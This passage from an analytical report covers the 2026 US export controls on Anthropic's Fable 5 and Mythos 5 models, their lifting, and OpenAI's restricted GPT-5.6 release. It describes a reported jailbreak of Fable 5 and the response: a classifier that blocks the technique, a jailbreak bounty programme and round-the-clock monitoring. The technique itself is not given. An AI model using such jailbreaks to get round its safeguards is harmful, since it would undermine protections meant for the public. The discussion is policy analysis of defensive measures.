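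Lutnick based the exemption on his department's evaluation of the models' "diversion risks" and his own determination that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for trusted partners to use Mythos 5. In the passages that reporters quoted, he did not explain what these safeguards were. Axios, like Wingrove and Metz, wrote that it was unclear how Anthropic had satisfied the government.

They were probably controls on who could use the model. Approved organisations use Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, so a better defence against jailbreaks would make little difference to them. The government could instead check whether each organisation was trustworthy and could keep other people out. This fits the earlier dispute over SK Telecom much better than it fits Amazon's report. It would also explain why Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5 even though it is more dangerous. A list of approved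 customers was enough to settle who could use Mythos 5, whereas Fable 5 had no such list and needed a technical fix.

In return, Anthropic had promised to cooperate with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for both models. Lutnick did not elaborate, but the mention of releases suggests that the company had promised to involve the government in decisions about when to offer its models and to whom. A source told Axios that the two sides were discussing a formal framework for handling security concerns before a launch.

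Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed and to alter the list of approved organisations "at any time". A bank or power company on the list could therefore lose access to Mythos 5 even if it did nothing wrong.

He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. People close to the talks told Semafor that the two sides were moving towards releasing it but had no clear timetable. On the same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, so Anthropic was no longer the only developer in this position.

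### The June 30 letter

Anthropic expected the talks to continue through the weekend, and the government lifted the controls four days later. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) quotes a second letter to Brown, dated June 30, in which Lutnick wrote that exporting the Mythos or Fable models no longer required a licence. Lutnick also announced the decision on X, where he attributed it to BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The word "now" implies that the risks had fallen since June 12, so he did not have to admit that the first order was a mistake.

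Lutnick listed Anthropic's commitments to proactively detect and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to DW, which cited a Reuters report on the letter. The second commitment is broader than its counterpart in the June 26 letter, which covered only the two existing models.

Lutnick also warned in the letter that Commerce could bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The firm notes that he set no criteria for doing so and promised Anthropic no notice, hearing or appeal. The news reports on the letter don't mention any of these either.

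The second condition is also legally odd. The rule Lutnick cited covers the risk of a model reaching foreign military intelligence, and a failure to cooperate on standards for a future model would not show that Mythos 5 or Fable 5 was likely to end up there. This may not matter in practice, since Anthropic had already shown that it would comply before disputing an order.

Anthropic got its models back by accepting private promises that applied only to itself, rather than through the published rules for every developer that it had wanted. The company seems to have been aware of this, since its post announcing Fable 5's return repeated that such rules "should be codified in strong regulation and applied equally" to all frontier developers.

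The same post gives the fullest account of what the company offered the government:

- earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help government testers;
- quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and a chance to test the repairs;
- dedicated teams and computing power for joint research;
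- work on a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

These promises are a limited concession. Anthropic wrote that they combined existing work with new proposals, and the government had already tested Fable 5 before its launch. The research teams and computing power look new. The company gave no minimum period for early access and did not promise to wait for approval before releasing a model, so the government still has no formal veto. But a company that ignored a bad test result would now know that Commerce could respond with another letter.

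### What changed in Fable 5

The only technical change Anthropic describes is a new classifier. Working with the government, the company trained it to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic mentions no retraining of the underlying model and no technical change to Mythos 5.

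The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Such false alarms were already a common complaint about Fable 5, and Anthropic said it would try to reduce them. By its own account, the company had made the product somewhat worse for ordinary users in order to block work it considered routine and defensive.

It is doubtful how much safer this made the models. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, and the government mainly feared that a hostile state would find others. A classifier trained on Amazon's method may catch close variants of it, but Anthropic published no results for different methods.

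Some other measures address that problem more directly. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers could submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also began setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and promised to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the most severe kind of jailbreak. In June the government acted before Anthropic had produced a fix, so a faster response might prevent a repeat even if the safeguards fail just as often.

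The new classifier alone therefore does not adequately explain the government's change of mind. On June 30 officials accepted a repair for one bypass and a set of promises. Either they had concluded that the original danger was smaller than they had first thought, or they now trusted Anthropic to handle the next jailbreak. CAISI's reported view that even the launch safeguards were very strong supports the first explanation. Lutnick gave the second in September, when Axios asked him whether he trusted Amodei. "We trust Anthropic," he replied. "They've done what we asked."

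Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1 through Anthropic's own apps and developer platform. The company said access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services would follow as quickly as possible. Until July 7, subscribers on most paid plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. After that, they had to buy credits to use it.

Mythos 5 came back more slowly. The June 30 letter removed its licence requirement too, so Anthropic no longer needed permission to offer it to a partner in Germany or Japan. But the company said the same day that it had restored access for "a set of US organizations" and was still coordinating with the government on the remaining Glasswing partners in the US and abroad. The government therefore still had a say in who could use the model after dropping the licence requirement.

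## Whether Anthropic was singled out and what other developers faced

Lutnick's June 12 letter named only Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale worldwide, although Anthropic said that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as Fable 5 without a jailbreak. Officials say they acted against Anthropic because only its models were dangerous enough to warrant it and because the company would not cooperate. Critics suspect that the administration was punishing a company it already disliked. Two weeks after the letter, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, and its treatment of OpenAI is the best available check on both explanations.

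### The Mythos threshold

The day after the letter, an administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not threaten national security because none surpassed Mythos's level. The official added that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration, which first wanted to be sure that the government's own national security systems were strong enough.

GPT-5.5 is the main problem for this explanation. In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described it as already matching Mythos. The two models also scored about the same on expert hacking tasks in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, with 71% for GPT-5.5 and 69% for Mythos. A model equal to Mythos passes the official's first test because it doesn't surpass Mythos, but it fails the second because it is "at Mythos level".

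Officials could answer that the models differ in ways that similar test scores don't show. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, argues that several public models can spot many of the same flaws as Mythos, but that Mythos is unusual in combining flaws into working attacks without human help. Mythos 5 was also somewhat stronger than Mythos Preview. Either point might justify treating Anthropic's model differently, but officials have published neither the threshold nor any test results. The classified threshold that the June 2 executive order called for did not exist yet.

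The government's treatment of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, is better evidence that officials had a threshold in mind. A source told Axios, in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI faced restrictions even though it had no comparable feud with the administration. By then officials had a motive to look consistent, but their interest in GPT-5.6 began earlier. The same source said OpenAI had been working with them on the release since before Anthropic shut its models down.

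A threshold also doesn't explain why officials chose such a drastic measure. They call the order a last resort, which fits OpenAI's case, since OpenAI agreed to a request and officials never had to decide whether to force the company to comply. But they had milder options with Anthropic on June 12, such as a longer deadline or a letter that covered only Fable 5 and exempted close allies.

Restricting one company also achieves little if its competitors' models can do the same things. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research group FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market" (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026).

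### The Pentagon dispute

The case that the order was retaliation starts with the Pentagon's attempt in February to blacklist Anthropic over its limits on military use. *Why did the White House pull Anthropic's most powerful AI model?*, published within days of the order by the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, set out the argument: the government had published little evidence of a danger, Trump often goes after perceived opponents, and the administration was relaxing limits on selling AI chips to China while cutting off Anthropic's customers in allied countries.

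Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, added to the suspicion when he wrote on X that his department had thrown Anthropic out of its building for good three months earlier, and that each passing day showed it had been right, as LaPresse (2026) reported on June 14. The post shows that he was pleased, but not that he helped make the decision, and news reports do not name him among the officials who took part in the June 12 calls.

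A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon fight was "completely unrelated", and David Sacks also denied a link. These denials are weak evidence on their own, since officials would be unlikely to admit to retaliation, but other evidence supports them. The White House and the Pentagon had been treating Anthropic differently for months. In April an administration official said there was progress with the White House but none with the Department of War, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who pressed Amodei on June 12, had helped bring the company back into favour.

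Parts of the government also depended on Anthropic. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that Anthropic engineers were reportedly helping the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. Commerce left every other Claude model on sale and lifted the controls after 18 days, whereas an administration set on hurting the company would have had reason to go further.

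Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and did not publicly accuse the government of retaliation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, saw that restraint as a very good sign, whether or not there was a connection. But it is little evidence of what Anthropic believed, because a company trying to get its best product back on the market would have been foolish to accuse the people who could allow its return.

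The contrast with chip exports is weaker evidence of retaliation than it looks. It shows that the administration had no consistent policy on keeping AI from foreigners, but that could be the result of confusion or of different officials handling different issues.

### Complaints about Anthropic's attitude

A third explanation, based on officials' own comments, is that they were annoyed with Anthropic. "Everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor," one told Axios, adding that some colleagues had argued for giving the company a chance and now felt it had "screwed" them. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said the two sides "just speak in different languages". If Anthropic couldn't make its models impossible to jailbreak, the source said, the solution might be an "attitude fix" that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy".

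Another such source told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the model or pause access. On this account, the same model with the same jailbreak could have avoided export controls if the company had behaved differently. That is awkward for the government because Lutnick's letter was based on a risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence, and Amodei's manner on the phone did not affect that risk.

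But some of this complaint is reasonable. A regulator has good reason to consider an order when a company refuses a request to pause, and Anthropic left Fable 5 running past the deadline. Officials should be able to respond to a refusal without being accused of holding a grudge. They made it harder to believe they had no grudge by mixing the refusal with complaints about communication and ideology.

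The government also made technical demands, according to a US official, who told Axios that Anthropic first tried to show it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA found its changes inadequate and made it do more. If so, friendlier negotiators were not enough to get the models back. This account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI's researchers thought even the launch safeguards were extraordinarily strong, though CAISI may have thought highly of the safeguards in general and still wanted a better fix for Amazon's technique.

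### Ball, Thierer and the order's defenders

Dean Ball, one of the order's best-known critics, had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration. He wrote on the night of the order that he could not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery", but found it "simply cartoonish" either way. In other posts collected by thezvi, he said he had no words for an administration that wanted to sell advanced chips to China but keep Britain from using the best American models. He thought the executive branch probably had the authority to issue the order. To people who said Anthropic had asked for regulation, he replied that regulation is "a high-dimensional space" and that the administration had picked a very wrong point in it.

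Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, opposes much of the regulation that Anthropic wants. He wrote that the company had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington", and he understood why many people would say it had brought the order on itself. But he thought they should judge the order on its merits, not out of a desire for "payback politics", and he called it "truly outrageous". He asked how the government planned to check everyone who used the model. He also wrote that the NSA's larger role under the June 2 order, talk of the government taking stakes in AI companies, and this latest order together amounted to "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI".

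Thierer's criticism is more credible because he had good reason to welcome Anthropic's trouble. His argument also doesn't depend on the officials' motive. Even if they sincerely feared Fable 5, they had still taken control of a commercial product by private letter.

Named defenders of the order outside government are much harder to find, and those who spoke up mostly talked about Anthropic. Just Security reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" and wrote that "one reaps what one sows". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen apparently approved of the order too, though the evidence is a post by Ball attacking him for calling it "based", internet slang for admirable.

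Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, made a more serious argument. He told Axios that government should have authority over AI despite its present lack of expertise, because a sport needs a referee who doesn't play for one of the teams. That supports giving someone in government the power to stop a release, but neither he nor LeCun argued that Amazon's finding justified a worldwide licence requirement. *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* (Kahn, 2026) mentions unnamed people who were willing to give the government some benefit of the doubt because Fable 5's safeguards might have been too weak.

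### What evidence would settle it

The government could support its threshold explanation with a document from before June 12 that set the threshold and gave results for both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5. It would help even more to know whether anyone tried Amazon's technique on GPT-5.5 before the letter went out. If officials knew that Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 gave similar answers but acted only against Fable 5, they would have to explain why the underlying models' other abilities mattered more.

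Officials' messages to one another would be the important evidence on retaliation. Mentions of the Pentagon dispute while they were making the decision would support a claim of retaliation, as would a plan from February or March, before Mythos was public, to use export controls against Anthropic. In the Pentagon case, the California court could examine the department's own emails and statements. No court has examined such records for the June 12 letter, because the only known lawsuit over it ended early.

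Notes from the calls would show whether officials would have accepted a short pause and whether Anthropic offered one. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick in June asked about some of this.

On the evidence so far, the capability of Anthropic's models probably explains why officials were watching the company so closely, and the failed talks explain why they moved from a request to an order. The Pentagon dispute may have made them quicker to assume bad faith, but there is no direct evidence that it caused the order. Still, officials who had called the company a bad actor were poorly placed to judge a borderline technical question about its product in a single day.

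### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its release, including at White House meetings with its chief executive, Sam Altman, in early June. On June 24 Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it, a source told Axios. Two White House offices, Cairncross's cyber office and the one that handles science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of customers. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

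OpenAI complied on June 26, the day Lutnick let selected organisations return to Mythos 5. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that about 20 companies got GPT-5.6 and that the government had approved them. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". The difference matters because a company that only shares a list can ignore objections to it. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* supports Axios' account, reporting that Altman told staff in a memo that the administration was approving customers case by case. It adds that the criteria for approval were unclear.

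OpenAI rated Sol, its strongest GPT-5.6 model, below the most dangerous level of hacking ability on its scale. Fortune (2026) reported that in tests on Firefox and Chrome, Sol found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. The government's threshold was therefore either lower than OpenAI's top level or based on a different measure.

OpenAI objected politely, writing that it didn't want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". Altman told staff that he had said the same to the government. The company described the arrangement as a stopgap until agencies finished the framework required by the June 2 order.

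The limits lasted less than two weeks. On July 7, OpenAI announced that it would make the models generally available on July 9, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). The article cites Axios for the claim that the White House had cleared the launch. A White House official disputed that wording in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that the administration had given no approval or clearance because OpenAI didn't need any.

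OpenAI faced much milder consequences than Anthropic. It never had to withdraw a product from customers, and none of these reports mentions a BIS letter to OpenAI or a threat of penalties. Much of the difference comes from timing, because delaying a launch disrupts far fewer people than recalling a product. But Anthropic had also given the government advance notice and let it test Fable 5, and before June 12 a developer could reasonably have thought that was enough.

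### Whether the US now licenses AI models

The June 2 order's section on frontier models states that it authorises no mandatory licensing. Axios reported that Sacks had secured this approach because he believed licensing would let the biggest companies capture their regulator. *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that, ten days later, critics were describing the controls on Anthropic as licensing under another name. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the controls were "a backdoor licensing regime".

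For 18 days, the letter legally required Anthropic to have a licence to provide Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to foreign users, and BIS could refuse one. This requirement did not apply to the whole industry. OpenAI needed no licence for GPT-5.6, and no statute required it to wait for the White House.

In practice, though, a request from an official was hard to refuse when companies had just watched Commerce shut down a competitor within hours. "Companies will not screw with the White House," a person familiar with the matter told Axios on June 13. OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay anyway, given how closely it was already working with the government, but refusing would have been reckless.

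Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, came close to saying this openly at his July 14 hearing. Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, praised Anthropic's cooperation but asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of a company's models if it ignores the voluntary process set out in the June order, and that developers now know this.

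His remark is the strongest evidence for the licensing argument because he is in charge of the controls and was speaking on the record about other companies. The threat has legal limits, since an export-control letter relies on the disputed theory that using a model over the internet is an export, and it can't forbid sales to Americans in the US. But those limits might not help other developers much, because few could sort their users by nationality better than Anthropic did.

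Only the most capable models seem to have faced government limits. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model that performs nearly as well as its Opus line, around the time Fable 5 returned, and Kahn reports no government limits on it. That fits the threshold the official described in June. The term "licensing regime" is therefore too broad if it suggests that every new model needs permission.

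Ball complained that this arrangement is worse than an ordinary licensing law, under which a company can read the requirements and challenge a refusal. In the passage Kahn quotes, he describes a system in which "the requirements change constantly and are always a secret", even from the administration, which makes them up as it reacts to events. He concluded that officials would enforce them more harshly against companies they dislike. Without a published standard, neither side can show whether officials treated a company such as Anthropic worse than its competitors.

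Secret rules may also make companies less open. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI developers from being frank with the government about their models, Nolan reports. However, OpenAI cooperated early and then faced a fairly short delay, which could encourage frankness. A developer looking at both cases would probably talk to the White House early, but might think harder about publishing how dangerous its model could be.

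Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, thinks it is a mistake to concentrate on checks before release. She told Axios that commercial pressure would rush them, and that staff could misuse a model, or adversaries steal it, before its release. She would have a technically capable agency regularly assess the strongest models inside each company, perhaps every quarter. Such assessments could have given officials more than a day to consider a jailbreak of Fable 5, though they would not have found one that Amazon discovered only after launch.

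### The framework and the bills

By early July, Kahn was citing a Financial Times report that officials and the leading developers were working on explicit, voluntary cybersecurity standards. A company that met them could reasonably expect the government not to object to a release. Such standards would answer part of Ball's criticism, as long as companies could read them.

A White House official said agencies had finished the executive order's framework by its August 1 deadline and were discussing next steps with industry. The text was still not public on August 6, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), so outsiders couldn't tell whether the framework set a clear threshold or what happened to companies that declined to take part.

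It is also hard to establish whether Commerce has sent another developer a letter like Anthropic's. BIS sends such letters privately, and House members have asked about this, but no public answer is known. The public learned of the June 12 letter because a large product went offline. A letter about an unreleased model, or one that a company could obey quietly, might never become public.

Kessler told the July hearing that he expected the government to write more rules on releasing frontier models, but said he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of through open rules that apply equally to everyone. Only Congress can give the government a clear power to stop a release inside the US.

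Lieu, one of the four House members who had questioned Lutnick, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran. It would require frontier developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models in a catastrophe. Anthropic clearly had that ability already. In his account of the bill, Lieu doesn't say who could order a shutdown or on what evidence, the points in dispute in June.

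The revised FRONTIER Act deals with that power more directly. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who also signed the letter to Lutnick, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the original bill. Lieu describes that version as focused on disclosure, risk management and assessments under a single national standard. Trahan had revised it by December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) groups the revised bill with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

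Schiff's bill comes closest to explicit licensing, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Trahan's bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so it is less clear what a company would have to do to avoid being blocked. The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which is close to what Toner proposed. None of the three bills had become law by December 4, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.
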